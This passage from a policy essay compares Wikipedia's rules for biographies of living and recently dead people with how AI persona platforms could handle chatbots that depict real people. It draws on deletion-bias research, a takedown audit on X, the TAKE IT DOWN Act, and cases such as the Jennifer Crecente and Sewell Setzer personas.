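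One editor suggested working through the backlog by tagging 5,000 biographies a week, which would have taken ten weeks, and about 73% of those who commented agreed. MacDonald proposed starting with the articles that had lacked sources longest and giving editors a month to rescue each batch. The administrator who closed the discussion on February 7 found a "surprisingly clear consensus" for some special form of proposed deletion. Editors had suggested deadlines from two days to more than a month, and eventually settled on seven days.

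By then, volunteers had cut the number of unsourced biographies by more than 10%. Across all subjects, the number of articles tagged "unsourced" fell from over 314,000 fifteen years ago to about 39,000 when a cleanup drive began in March 2026, according to The Signpost (2026). The Signpost gives much of the credit to such drives, in which volunteers search for sources together. The seven-day rule may have helped by stopping new unsourced biographies from piling up, but these totals can't show how much because they don't count biographies separately.

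### A tag that is harder to remove than to prevent

Under Wikipedia's policy on proposed deletion of biographies of living people, an editor may add the seven-day tag only if the biography has no source of any kind for anything it states about the person. If a new article on a jazz drummer has a single link, to a fan's blog that mentions where he was born, editors may not add the tag.

If the article had no link, an editor could tag it. Once the tag is properly in place, editors may remove it only after someone adds a reliable source that supports at least one statement about the drummer, so adding the fan's blog on the third day would be too late.

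This confuses people, as the policy page acknowledges, but it prevents a lot of argument. An editor going through new biographies only has to see whether there is a source, which takes seconds. Editors have to judge a source's reliability only when somebody adds one during the seven days, which happens far less often. If the new source is borderline, they take the article to a deletion discussion.

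Before tagging the drummer's article, an editor should look for sources, remove anything contentious and check whether a vandal has deleted the references. The editor should then tell the article's creator about the tag. After seven days, an administrator who didn't add the tag checks the page history and the talk page, then deletes the article or moves it to draft. Anyone who is ready to add a reliable source can have it restored.

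One newspaper citation for the drummer's birthplace is enough to save the article, even if ten other paragraphs have no source. The ordinary living-persons rules still require editors to remove contentious claims from those paragraphs at once. The tag mainly tests whether anyone cares enough about a biography to find one good source for it. A hoaxer who knows the rule can avoid the tag by citing any website.

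### Whose biographies editors try to delete

The slower routes leave more to editors' judgment, which may not be the same for everyone. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) compared how quickly editors nominated men's and women's biographies for deletion discussions. It covered 1,975,779 biographies and 84,366 discussions from Wikipedia's start in January 2001 to November 2023. Editors had nominated about 5.5% of the women's biographies and 4% of the men's.

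This simple comparison could be misleading, because many of the women's biographies are newer and a larger share are about living people. The researchers therefore used a Cox model, which estimates the rate at which editors nominate articles that have lasted to a given age for deletion, and multiplies that rate by a factor for each characteristic of the subject. The coefficient for women was 0.23, so the nomination rate for a woman's biography was about 26% higher than for a comparable man's at any given age (e^0.23 ≈ 1.26).

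Being alive mattered far more. The nomination rate for historical figures, meaning people born before 1907, was about 80% lower than for living people. It was also lower for people born later who had died. Living women were nominated fastest, but the relative gap between the sexes was widest among historical figures, where the ratio of women's rate to men's was about one and a half times the ratio among living people.

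Huq and Ciampaglia suggest several reasons why editors might challenge living people's biographies sooner. Some subjects are only briefly famous, and some promote themselves. The study can't separate these factors' effects from that of the living-persons policy.

Once a discussion began, women's biographies were less likely to be deleted. Among discussions that reached an outcome, 46% of those about women ended in deletion, compared with 52% of those about men. Editors also took longer to agree to delete a woman's biography, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the discussion. About 20% of the women's biographies that editors merged or redirected went to an article about a man, while fewer than 2% of the men's went to an article about a woman.

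According to Huq and Ciampaglia's summary, the sociologist Francesca Tripodi had found a similar pattern among 22,174 biographies that editors nominated for deletion between 2017 and 2020. Women's biographies were more likely to be nominated and more likely to survive nomination. Tripodi interprets this to mean that editors mistake notable women for non-notable ones.

Worku and colleagues, by contrast, found no systematic bias in deletion decisions. But they studied articles on subjects that interest men or women, which might include a video game or a fashion label. They also looked only at what happened after nomination, so editors could still be nominating too many women's biographies for deletion, even if they decide every discussion fairly.

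The evidence for hasty nominations is fairly good but not conclusive. The Cox model doesn't include an article's length or number of sources, so women's biographies might draw faster nominations because they start out shorter. The higher survival rate fits Tripodi's explanation, but it could also reflect the work of Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write and defend biographies of women. The study covers only deletion discussions, so it can't show whether speedy deletion or the seven-day rule treats women differently.

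Losing a Wikipedia article can make a scientist harder to find, but she would usually be relieved to lose an unwanted sexual chatbot of herself. Persona platforms should therefore look for a different bias, by recording how long they take to remove personas of women and of men and checking whether one group waits longer.

### A seven-day rule for personas

A platform could adapt the seven-day rule for personas that are already public and seem to depict a real person. A moderator would hide the persona until its creator showed that the subject had agreed or was a public figure. Creators would also need a chance to show that the character was invented.

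Suppose a persona called "Emma Clark, strict maths teacher" has been public for two months when a moderator notices that its greeting names a school and its picture looks like a snapshot. The platform has no record of who Clark is or of her consent. The moderator tags the persona, which closes it to everyone except its creator, and tells the creator how to get the tag lifted.

On Wednesday the creator sends a screenshot in which "Miss Clark" says she finds the chatbot funny. On Wikipedia, even a poor source prevents the deletion tag. The platform shouldn't copy that part of the rule, because a pupil can easily fake a screenshot. It should accept only consent that it has confirmed with Clark herself. A moderator's first check is still simple, because they only need to see whether the platform has confirmed consent on file.

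The creator tries again on Friday with a local newspaper story about a teaching prize that Clark won. The story is genuine and the newspaper is reliable, but one local story doesn't make someone a public figure, so the tag stays. The following Monday, a second moderator checks the file and deletes the persona.

Ten days later the creator appeals, now claiming that Clark is fictional and that the picture came from an image generator. A third moderator searches the web for the picture, finds it on the school's staff page and rejects the appeal. The creator's false statement also gives the platform a reason to suspend the account. If the search had found nothing and the creator had provided the generator's original files, the moderator should have restored the persona, preferably without the school's name.

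Wikipedia leaves a tagged biography visible during the seven days so that strangers can find sources for it. A stranger can't consent on Clark's behalf, so a platform has no similar reason to leave her persona open. Because the persona is already hidden, a longer deadline would do her little harm, and the platform could give creators a month to reply if seven days proved too short for people who rarely log in.

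For public figures, the platform should let any user supply the evidence. Otherwise a good satirical persona of a senator could be removed because its creator had stopped using the site, even though anyone could easily prove that she is a senator. That proof would be enough to remove the tag, but it would not excuse a persona made for sexual role-play. Moderators should remove that kind of persona immediately, along with any whose greeting accuses a named person of a crime, instead of giving the creator seven days to reply, because no reply could make them acceptable.

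The backlog would be much larger than Wikipedia's. If a fifth of Character.AI's chatbots looked like real people, moderators tagging 5,000 a week would need almost 14 years to finish. Finishing in a year would mean tagging about 69,000 a week. Software could add most of the tags, but it would wrongly hide many invented characters with ordinary names. The platform should start with personas that have several signs of a real subject, such as a snapshot and a named school, and tag the rest only as it gains the staff to answer creators.

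### Keeping a page from coming back

After deleting a biography, a Wikipedia administrator can lock its title so that ordinary editors can't create a page there. Administrators can also blacklist a pattern of titles. In 2007 they deleted the articles on two boys whom police had recovered from an alleged kidnapper. Editors redirected the boys' names to the article about him, and administrators locked those redirects against editing.

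Even when a title isn't locked, anyone who wants to restore a deleted biography has to show that it now complies with policy, and the person who objected to the original doesn't have to prove the case again. Restoring the biography without significant changes requires consensus, and where possible the editor should first talk to the administrator who deleted it. Other editors judge a rewritten version on its merits.

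Huq and Ciampaglia found 28,244 Wikipedia entries that someone had re-created after an earlier deletion discussion. Re-creation can be legitimate, because people can become notable and editors can find better sources. The article on Clarice Phelps, the first African American woman to help discover a chemical element, was deleted and reinstated three times while editors argued over whether she was notable. A permanent lock on the page would have ended that debate too early.

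Locking a title works fairly well on Wikipedia because a biography needs the right name for readers to find it. If someone re-created Phelps's article as "Clarise Felps", few readers would look for it there, and a patroller might notice the copy. A persona doesn't need the exact name. Clark's pupils can rename theirs "Emma Clarke" or "Miss C" and share the link in a group chat, and everyone in the class will know who it is. Changing a letter in a pop star's name also makes little difference, since fans will still recognize her and the model probably will too.

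A platform therefore has to compare more than names. It can keep a fingerprint of the deleted picture, a short code computed from the image that still matches after slight cropping or color changes. It can also compare new greetings and definitions with the deleted ones, and look more closely at new personas from the same account. No single match should be enough to block a persona, because many people are named Emma Clark and creators copy one another's greetings. But if the name is close and the picture matches, the new persona should stay hidden until a moderator reviews it.

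This means keeping a small file on Clark after her persona is removed. That is easier to justify than a database of private people's faces, because the platform would keep files only on people whom somebody has already imitated. Clark should still be able to have her file erased. If she later agrees to a persona, her confirmed consent should override the block.

### Copies on other sites

A company can remove many characters quickly when it has a strong enough reason. In September 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI take down chatbots reportedly based on characters from Star Wars, Marvel and Pixar films. According to *Infringement Through Imitation* (Herrera, 2026), Character.AI reportedly removed all those that infringed Disney's rights, though it was unclear whether the law required this. Herrera concludes that such chatbots most likely infringe copyright, and that the platform should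 be liable because it generates, distributes and controls the characters.

Disney had several advantages over Clark. It has lawyers, and many of its characters have distinctive names, so a search for "Darth Vader" produces few false matches. Nobody owns a copyright in their own personality, so Clark would have to rely on other laws or on the platform's own rules. The removals show that Character.AI could act on a whole catalog of names, but users may still have been able to bring the characters back under slightly different ones.

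Users can also take a deleted character to another site, as they did with image-generation models from the sharing site Civitai. Many of these models were small add-on files that users had trained on photographs of one person, which let anyone generate new pictures of that person. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people. Users copied many of the files before they disappeared. By July, the journalist Emanuel Maiberg had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models.

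Civitai's ban still took the models off a site where people browsed for them, so anyone without a copy had to know where else to look. But it could not delete files that people had already downloaded, and news of the ban encouraged people to make copies. This is another reason to hide a persona as soon as a moderator tags it, because leaving it open during a week's notice would give every user time to save its text and picture.

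Personas are even easier to move than Civitai's models. Somebody had to collect photographs and train each of those models, whereas most personas are little more than a name and a greeting. A user can paste these into a rival service in less than a minute, and the language model there will generate the rest.

A persona copied to a new site starts without its old audience. Removing a singer's persona that has millions of chats and ranks high in search results can therefore spare her a great deal of exposure, even if copies survive. Clark benefits less, because her persona's whole audience may be thirty pupils who can all follow a new link. Companies could share fingerprints of deleted pictures, as some already do for intimate images posted without consent. That would catch Clark's photograph on any site that took part, but not a persona called "Miss C" with no picture.

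## Answering the person who is depicted

Emma Clark may hear about the persona that depicts her from a colleague or a pupil before moderators notice it, and then she needs somewhere to complain. In 2005 John Seigenthaler got the lies about him removed from Wikipedia's page history by contacting its founder. Few people could do that today, but Wikipedia now has more ordinary ways to complain.

### What a subject can do on Wikipedia

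Suppose an architect finds that the Wikipedia article about him gives the wrong year for his degree, makes him sound guilty in a lawsuit he settled, and includes his home address.

Wikipedia discourages people from writing about themselves, but its policy on biographies of living persons lets them fix very obvious errors, such as a wrong year, and remove claims that have no source or a poor one.

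The lawsuit is harder because he isn't a neutral judge of it. He should explain the problem on the article's talk page, or post a help request on his own user talk page. If nobody answers, he can ask uninvolved editors on the public living-persons noticeboard to check that the article is fair and properly sourced.

He shouldn't repeat the address on any of these pages, because that would publish it again. He can delete it from the article and write privately to the oversight team, the volunteers who can hide text from the page history. They also handle potentially libelous statements. For other legal or serious concerns, he can email the volunteer response team with a link to the article and the details. If editors and administrators still haven't satisfied him, he can contact the Wikimedia Foundation.

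These routes suit patient people. The policy warns subjects that "impolite or demanding behavior, even if entirely understandable, will often be less effective". That is probably true when volunteers do the work, but a man who has just read a claim that he cheated his clients may find it hard to be polite.

### Subjects who blank their own articles

He may instead delete the whole article without logging in, which looks like vandalism to a patroller. The living-persons policy asks editors to consider that whoever made the edit may be the subject, trying to remove something harmful. They should invite him to explain his concerns and not treat the edit as vandalism.

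The Arbitration Committee adopted the principle behind this in December 2005, within weeks of Seigenthaler's op-ed. It reasoned that people are tempted to get involved in articles about themselves, especially when the text is wrong or strongly negative, and may behave badly when they do. It said editors should treat this as a newcomer's mistake and not berate the person.

This leniency affects how editors treat the architect, but not the article's content. If he deletes a well-sourced paragraph about a roof that collapsed, another editor can restore it and explain why. By contrast, his avowed rivals and anyone in a significant dispute with him, on or off Wikipedia, should not edit his biography at all.

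### Deletion at the subject's request

If the architect wants the whole article gone, editors debate it in a deletion discussion. If they don't reach a consensus, the article normally stays. But if the subject is relatively unknown, isn't a public figure, and has asked for deletion, the administrator who closes the discussion may delete the article when editors can't reach even a rough consensus.

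The subject's request therefore works as a tiebreaker. It can't override a consensus to keep the article. When there is no consensus, the administrator "may" delete the article but doesn't have to, so two equally obscure architects could get different answers.

Wikipedia's BLP courtesy deletion proposal, which never won consensus, would have gone much further by letting a person of marginal notability ask any administrator to delete their biography. The administrator would first check that the request was genuine, for example by phoning the person at work, and then tag the article. If no editor with more than 100 edits to articles objected within 72 hours, the administrator could delete the page and lock its title and likely variants, such as "John R. Smith" for "John Smith".

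An editor who objected would have to open a deletion discussion and produce published evidence that the subject was clearly a public figure. Keeping the article would require a consensus, so a split debate would end in deletion. Editors could restore it later only if a two-thirds majority agreed and the subject had become more notable since the deletion.

The case for the proposal was that Wikipedia should observe events and not take part in them. The proposal compares a famous actress with a man known only among stamp collectors. If leading newspapers have reported the actress's affair with a priest, a Wikipedia article that repeats the story does not affect her life further. But the stamp collector could suffer badly if Wikipedia repeated a 20-year-old newspaper report that he had spent two years in jail for fraud. Under the proposal, the more an article adds to someone's notability, the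 more willing editors should be to delete it on request.

The same example shows the problem with the proposal. If the man still sells rare stamps, his customers have good reason to want to know about the fraud. People with something to hide also have the most to gain from asking, so Wikipedia's coverage of minor figures would gradually become too favorable. Under the living-persons policy, editors shouldn't remove appropriate material simply because the subject objects. Seventy-two hours also gives a volunteer little time to find old newspaper stories. The tiebreaker is a better compromise for an encyclopedia because it helps subjects only when editors can't agree that the article is worth keeping.

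The rejected rule is better for personas. Deleting a chatbot of the stamp dealer doesn't hide his conviction from anyone, because the chatbot would have made up most of its answers about him. The platform should delete it if he asks, unless its creator can show that the dealer is a public figure.

### How often the Foundation removes something

The Wikimedia Foundation itself rarely grants requests to alter or remove content. In 2024 it received 664, not counting copyright complaints, and granted four, according to EFF's *The Internet Still Works* (2026). A decade earlier, it had received 304 such requests over two years. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) reports 532 for the second half of 2025, about 60% more than the six-month average for 2024, along with eleven copyright notices, of which it granted one.

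The count includes requests from companies and other organizations and leaves out everything that volunteers handle, so it doesn't show that Wikipedia turns away 99% of the people who complain about their biographies. If a page breaks no law and follows Wikipedia's policies, the Foundation's staff won't overrule the volunteers. A complaint about a degree would normally go to the talk page or the response team. To judge how well Wikipedia treats its subjects, one would need to know how long people who write to that team wait, and how often an article changes as a result.

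### Complaining about a persona

A Character.AI spokesperson told Fortune in 2023 that the company had received a small number of requests to remove characters' pictures and had complied. In October 2024, WIRED reported that getting a persona removed could take a week. That is a long time in a school, where a whole class can try a chatbot in one lunch break. Some people may wait longer, since the chatbot that Kieserman and colleagues reported was still on the site several months later.

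Character.AI says it removes characters that break its rules on its own initiative and "in response to user reports", as quoted in TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI*. But Clark may not be a user. Futurism's *Ghast in the Machine*, which covers a bereaved family's complaint, notes that Character.AI's terms contain an arbitration clause to stop users from suing but don't seem to address distress that users cause people outside the site. Someone who has never visited a persona platform shouldn't have to open an account and accept its terms to report a chatbot of herself.

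Unlike the architect, Clark may also be unable to point to the sentence she objects to. If a parent tells her that the persona confessed to hitting a pupil, a moderator may find no such line in anything its creator wrote. A screenshot would help, but it could be faked. The moderator should put the same question to the persona several times, because a model that has generated a false confession once may well do so again. If the confession doesn't recur, that proves little, and the platform should still remove the persona because Clark never agreed to it.

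### The same pictures, reported in two ways

The best evidence on how much a complaint form matters comes from a test on X. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make nude pictures of five women who don't exist. They used facial-recognition software and reverse-image searches to check that the faces matched no real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, making 50 posts. They then reported half the posts under X's policy on non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement, posing as the women in the pictures.

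X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the other 25 in three weeks and took no action against the accounts that had posted them, although its own policy called for permanent suspension.

The pictures were the same in both groups, and the gap is far too large to be chance. The researchers filed the copyright reports about a week later and had to give more details in them, such as a job and a street address, but it's hard to see how either could explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues attribute it to the law, since platforms had a legal duty to act on copyright notices but not on reports of non-consensual nudity. That seems right, though they tested only X, and the posts had drawn an average of eight views. X might have acted faster on a picture that was spreading.

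Other sites may not handle copyright claims as quickly. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a companion study of intimate pictures, found that only 4% of reported web addresses across web hosts came down within 48 hours.

Copyright is also poorly suited to protecting privacy. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so Clark could use it to remove a selfie but not the school's portrait of her. X sends the complaint, including the complainant's name and street address, to whoever posted the picture. A platform that did the same would give Clark's address to the pupils who were mocking her.

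### What the law now requires

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to remove an intimate picture or video within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. In a pretest for the X audit, reporting one copy left the others up, even on the same account.

The person in the picture can file the request or authorize someone else to do it. They have to sign it, identify the picture, state in good faith that it was published without their consent, and give contact details. The Act doesn't require them to send an identity document.

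The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing these duties on May 19, 2026, with civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). FTC guidance asks companies to accept requests from people without accounts, give each request a number, and tell the person when they have removed the picture or why they haven't. Anyone still waiting after 48 hours can report the platform, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.

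X now lets users report content under the Act. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a search of 16 services for suitable report forms in the week before the deadline. The search found some way to report on every service except Apple's App Store. Character.AI wasn't one of the 16. The search didn't test whether the services acted on reports, and X already had a form in 2024 when it left all 25 pictures up.

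The audit's lead author thinks legal pressure could fix that failure. But as Li says in Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (2026), victims still have to search for the pictures, report them and start again when they reappear on another site.

The Act probably applies to Character.AI, because users create the characters and the Act covers services that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content. A company that offers only its own ready-made personas might claim an exemption. Inside Privacy's *The Take It Down Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* describes an exemption for services that consist mainly of content the provider has selected in advance, where any chat is incidental to that content or depends on it.

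The Act would do little about most personas, even on a service it covers. The service would have to remove a realistic nude used as a persona's picture. It is less clear whether that duty extends to a picture the model generates in a private chat, because the duty applies to pictures "published" on the platform. Lingerie pictures like those Reuters got from Meta's celebrity chatbots probably aren't explicit enough to count. The Act covers only visual depictions, so it doesn't apply to a written sexual role-play with a persona of Clark, however explicit.

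Some other laws and proposals reach further.

| Law or bill | What it covers | Does it reach a text-only persona? |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate pictures and videos, real or fake | No |
| US copyright law | Photographs, writing and other original works | Only if the creator copied protected text |
| NO FAKES bill | Realistic digital copies of a person's voice or appearance | No |
| US state likeness laws | Mainly commercial use of a name, picture or voice, with details that vary by state | Sometimes, usually through a lawsuit |
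| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Information about identifiable people, including false information | Often, with exceptions for free expression |
| EU Digital Services Act | Content that is illegal under EU or national law | Yes, if the text is illegal, for example because it is defamatory |

Members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES bill in April 2025. It would require platforms to remove unauthorized digital copies of a person when the person copied notifies them, with exceptions for uses such as parody and news. A singer could use it against a persona that speaks in her voice, but not against one that only produces text.

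State likeness laws come closer because many of them protect names. In New York, for example, people can sue if their name is used for advertising or trade without their written consent. Julia Angwin's case against Grammarly's owner is about names used to sell a product. Clark would have a harder time arguing that a free chatbot made by her pupils was a commercial use. She might sue for defamation if the chatbot accused her of a crime. The federal law that kept Seigenthaler from suing Wikipedia protects websites from suits over users' posts, but it may not protect a company from suits over text its own model writes. But her pupils could share the chatbot long before any lawsuit ended.

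European law gives her more options. Under the GDPR, she could ask the company to correct or erase false information about her, and the company would normally have a month to respond. The Digital Services Act lets anyone notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal, and the service must make a decision and explain it. The European Commission published a code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content on June 10, 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *IRIS newsletter 2026-6* (2026). Transparency might help users understand that they are talking to a machine, but it wouldn't remove the persona, which is what Clark wants.

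None of these laws gives a person depicted by a text-only persona a removal deadline comparable to the 48 hours for intimate pictures. For now, quick removal depends on the platform's own rules.

### Could complaints silence criticism?

A process that removes a persona quickly at its subject's request could also help a senator get rid of satire. People already exploit the copyright takedown system, increasingly with the help of AI, according to the *Transparency Report Update* (2026) from Automattic, the company that runs WordPress.com. In the X audit, X accepted all 25 claims even though the women who supposedly owned the pictures didn't exist and their addresses were random.

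Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the TAKE IT DOWN Act encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". Platforms have a short deadline and face large fines if they leave a picture up, but they are immune from liability if they remove a lawful one in good faith. Pfefferkorn worries that people will use the Act against trans people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech that the administration dislikes. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he was going to use the bill for himself too.

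Wikipedia lets public figures complain but doesn't give them a veto. A politician can't have a well-documented scandal removed from an article just by objecting to it. The Foundation made four removals in 2024, which suggests that its staff, at least, don't give in easily.

Courts can still force the Foundation to remove content. On August 4, 2025, it removed information from the article on the businessman Caesar DePaço because of a Portuguese court order, according to JPxG, Bri and Soni (2025), in *Court order snips out part of Wikipedia article*. The order covered four categories of content and also required the Foundation to hand over IP and email addresses of eight editors who had added it. The rest of the article stayed up while the Foundation pursued an appeal. Wikipedia's rule protects well-sourced criticism from complaints, but not always from lawsuits. The demand for editors' details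 may also make other volunteers more cautious about what they add.

A persona platform would find Wikipedia's rule harder to apply. An editor who refuses to remove a bribery conviction can cite the newspapers that reported it, but a satirical persona's replies are invented during the conversation and have no such sources. The company also has less reason to refuse a removal request, because it earns little from one creator's joke about a senator, and deleting the joke is much cheaper than arguing with her lawyers.

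The platform should therefore base its decision on what the senator objects to. If the persona mocks her for dodging questions, the platform should keep it. If it says she took a bribe that no newspaper has reported, the platform should stop it from making that claim and leave the rest of the satire up. If somebody built it for sexual role-play, the platform should remove it, as it would Clark's.

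The platform should tell the creator about the complaint and give them a chance to answer before it removes any political satire. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no such step. That may be reasonable for nude pictures, which need to come down quickly, but it would be a bad model for satire.

### Handling Clark's complaint

Suppose Clark hears about "Miss C" on a Monday evening. The persona's page has a link marked "This is me", which opens a short form she can fill in without an account. She gives the persona's web address, says that the persona depicts her and leaves an email address.

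A moderator should work out whether harassment, privacy or copyright rules apply, so the form doesn't ask her to choose. On X, that choice decided whether a picture came down in a day or stayed up for at least three weeks, and most people would have no way of knowing which box to tick. If Clark mistakenly claims copyright in the school's photograph, the moderator should still treat her message as a request to remove the persona.

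She gets a reference number, and the software immediately hides the persona from everyone except its creator. This prevents her pupils from passing it around that evening if she is telling the truth, and the creator loses only a day or two of an audience if she is lying.

The platform then has to check that the complaint comes from Clark. The rejected Wikipedia proposal suggested a phone call to the subject's workplace, or a message from an address that wasn't webmail. A reply from Clark's school account would be enough here. Asking for her passport would give a chatbot company another sensitive document to protect, and might put her off complaining. On Tuesday a moderator confirms her identity, deletes the persona and writes to tell her.

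Some people will pretend to be the subject to annoy a rival creator. If the platform catches someone doing this, it can stop automatically hiding personas at that person's request. It also shouldn't hide political satire until a moderator has looked at it. Otherwise, a politician's staff could take every unflattering persona offline in the week before an election.

Wikipedia's leniency toward upset subjects is worth copying too. Clark might open an account and swear at the chatbot for an hour, or submit the form eleven times, and a spam filter could easily block her for that. Before the platform suspends anyone for abusing a persona, a moderator should check whether that person has said the persona depicts them.

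This process would not have helped Vanniall, the performer whom Meta's assistant Muse imitated in a private chat, because there was no persona to report. A company with a general-purpose assistant could let people register a standing refusal to be depicted, and train or instruct the model to follow it even when a user calls the character fictional. For public figures, the refusal should cover sexual role-play but not parody. It would work well for a distinctive name like Vanniall's but less well for Emma Clark's, because the model couldn't identify which Emma Clark a user meant unless the user mentioned her school.

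## Handling people who have recently died

Someone who has died can't file a complaint about a persona that depicts them, so a relative, a friend or a moderator has to object instead. Wikipedia's editors extend their policy on living people for a limited time after a death. That limit works fairly well for articles, but a platform policy with the same limit would not cover some of the worst personas.

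### When Wikipedia's protection ends

Under Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy, editors treat anyone born within the past 115 years as alive until a reliable source confirms the death. So the policy protects a chemist born in 1925 even if no newspaper has mentioned him since 1980. Editors presume that anyone born earlier is dead unless a reliable source shows that the person was alive within the past two years. If a person's birth date is unknown, editors estimate it from the events in the article. The policy doesn't cover missing people who have been declared dead.

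Presuming that a person is alive helps against hoaxes like the false reports in 2009 that two US senators had died. An editor who sees a rumor of a death online should wait for a reliable source before changing "is" to "was".

The policy generally stops applying once a source has confirmed a person's death. For people who have recently died, it can still apply for "six months, one year, two years at the outside", mainly to contentious material that affects their living relatives and friends, such as material about a possible suicide or a particularly gruesome crime.

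Suppose a novelist dies at home at 41, and someone adds to her article, without a source, that she took an overdose after her husband left her. If the policy on living people still covers her, editors must delete the whole sentence at once. If it doesn't, they must still delete the part about her husband, because he is alive, but Wikipedia's ordinary sourcing rule only permits them to remove the claim about the overdose. That claim could stay in the article with a "citation needed" tag, where her children could read it.

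### The dispute over who decides

In April 2021 a little-noticed edit to the policy made the extension depend on consensus among editors. An editor who wanted to keep protecting the novelist's article would first have had to persuade others. Editors put this requirement to a community vote in December 2023, and it was removed when the vote ended on January 26, 2024. The policy's May 2024 text lets the extension apply without prior agreement.

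The best argument for removing the condition was that an article would have no extra protection while editors debated whether to give it any. Readers and vandals arrive in the first days after a death, but formal votes on Wikipedia usually run for about a month, and even a quick discussion can take days.

The main argument against the extension was that a policy about living persons should stop applying when the person dies. This objection has substance, because Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and sourcing still apply to the dead, living relatives keep their own protection, and biographers need to be able to write frankly about people who can no longer be hurt. But most of what the extension keeps out has no good source, so it restricts biographers little, and the vote seems to have reached the right result.

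The restored wording is still vague. Under it, the policy "can" extend for one of three periods, but there is no rule for choosing among them. If one editor deletes a claim about the novelist fourteen months after her death and another restores it, they will probably still need to seek consensus, though by then the matter is usually less urgent.

### What happens to an article after a death

The fashion designer Kate Spade died by suicide in June 2018. Her Wikipedia article averaged 2,117 views per 48 hours before her death and got 3,417,416 in the 48 hours after it, roughly 1,600 times as many. Most deaths attract far less interest. The Pudding (2018), a site that publishes visual essays, counted more than 1,300 notable deaths over three years, and only 84 of those people's articles got more than half a million views in the first two days.

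Editing also jumps after a death. Keegan and Brubaker (2015), in *‘Is’ to ‘Was’*, collected the edit histories of 6,132 English Wikipedia biographies of people who died in 2012 and filtered out edits by bots and semi-automated tools. The median article went from one edit a year to 15 in the year after the death, and from one editor to eight. Of the 3,738 articles for which the researchers had an exact date of death, 873 were created on or after that day.

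Most of these editors were new to the article. People who had worked on it while its subject was alive made about 20% of the edits on the day of the death and about 10% during the rest of that week. Kranen, in *The ‘deaditors’ of Wikipedia*, also found in a smaller set of 26 articles that the editors who recorded the deaths usually hadn't worked on those articles before. Editing peaked around the death in 23 of the 26.

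When someone dies, editors remove their article from the "Living people" category, which marks articles as needing the policy's protection. Keegan and Brubaker expect volunteers who specialize in living people to watch the article less closely after that, though they didn't measure this. They also didn't count vandalism, but they noticed that some of the busiest editors on the day of a death were reverting vandals, and presumed that the news had attracted the vandals. There is therefore much better evidence for a rush of readers and editors than for a rush of vandals.

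The rush of attention after a death is also short. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (West, Leskovec and Potts, 2021) tracked mentions of 2,362 public figures who died between 2009 and 2014, from a year before each death to a year after. At the peak, the median person was mentioned about 95 times as often in the news as before death, and about 280 times as often on Twitter.

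The researchers modeled the share of documents mentioning a person *t* days after death as *at*<sup>−*b*</sup> + *c*. The first term describes a burst of mentions that fades, and *c* is a steady background level, which was close to the level before death. For the news, *b* was 1.34, so by day 10 the burst was about a twentieth of its day 1 size. The burst fell below the background level after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter.

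About 7% of the people studied had a very large increase in news mentions that lasted through the year after they died, and 11% had a similar increase on Twitter. Long-lasting increases were larger for people who died young or unnaturally, whose relatives are often the ones who most need the extension.

A month of extra care would cover the surge in interest for most public figures, while six months or more makes sense after a suicide or a murder. The study followed people for only a year, so it can't show whether two years is the right maximum. Interest can also return decades later. The software company Wolfram (2026) found that HBO's 2019 series *Chernobyl* sharply raised the usual number of views for the articles on the engineer Anatoly Dyatlov and the chemist Valery Legasov, who had died by suicide 31 years earlier.

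### Jennifer Crecente

In February 2006, Jennifer Crecente, an 18-year-old high school senior in Austin, Texas, was shot dead by her ex-boyfriend. Her father, Drew Crecente, later founded a nonprofit in her name to prevent teen dating violence and keeps a Google alert for mentions of her online.

On October 2, 2024, the alert led him to Character.AI. The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024) reports that a user he didn't recognize had made a persona with his daughter's full name and yearbook photograph. Its page described her as though she were alive, calling her a "video game journalist" and an expert in technology and pop culture, but she had been neither. Her father thought an AI-generated biography might have confused her with her uncle Brian Crecente, who founded the video game site Kotaku. A counter on the page showed at least 69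 chats, according to Analytics India Magazine.

Drew Crecente emailed the company without trying to talk to the persona, and his brother complained publicly on X in a post that The Daily Dot quoted. Character.AI replied to the post the same day, saying it was deleting the persona. Few bereaved families have a relative with an audience, and few would still have had an alert running 18 years after the death.

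Wikipedia's two-year limit would have expired in February 2008, thirteen years before Character.AI was founded. Even without a limit, the sourcing rules could have fixed only errors, such as the line about video games, and her father told the Post that the errors hardly mattered. He objected to a company hosting, and perhaps making money from, a chatbot of his murdered daughter, and a perfectly accurate one might have been worse.

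### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, minutes after messaging a Character.AI chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In March 2025 she found that the company was hosting a chatbot of her son.

Nolan (2025), in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide*, reports that Garcia's lawyers then ran a simple search in the app and found several more personas of her son. The personas used his picture, and the lawyers said that one offered calls in an imitation of his voice. Their descriptions and messages included "Get out of my room, I'm talking to my AI girlfriend" and "help me". Character.AI said the personas broke its terms and removed them. It also said it was adding to its blocklist of names and terms, which is meant to stop users from creating such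 characters.

Character.AI should have added Setzer's name and photograph to its blocklist the day it received his mother's lawsuit over his death. Finding a persona of an unknown teacher is hard, but the company had known who Setzer was for at least five months by the time it added his name.

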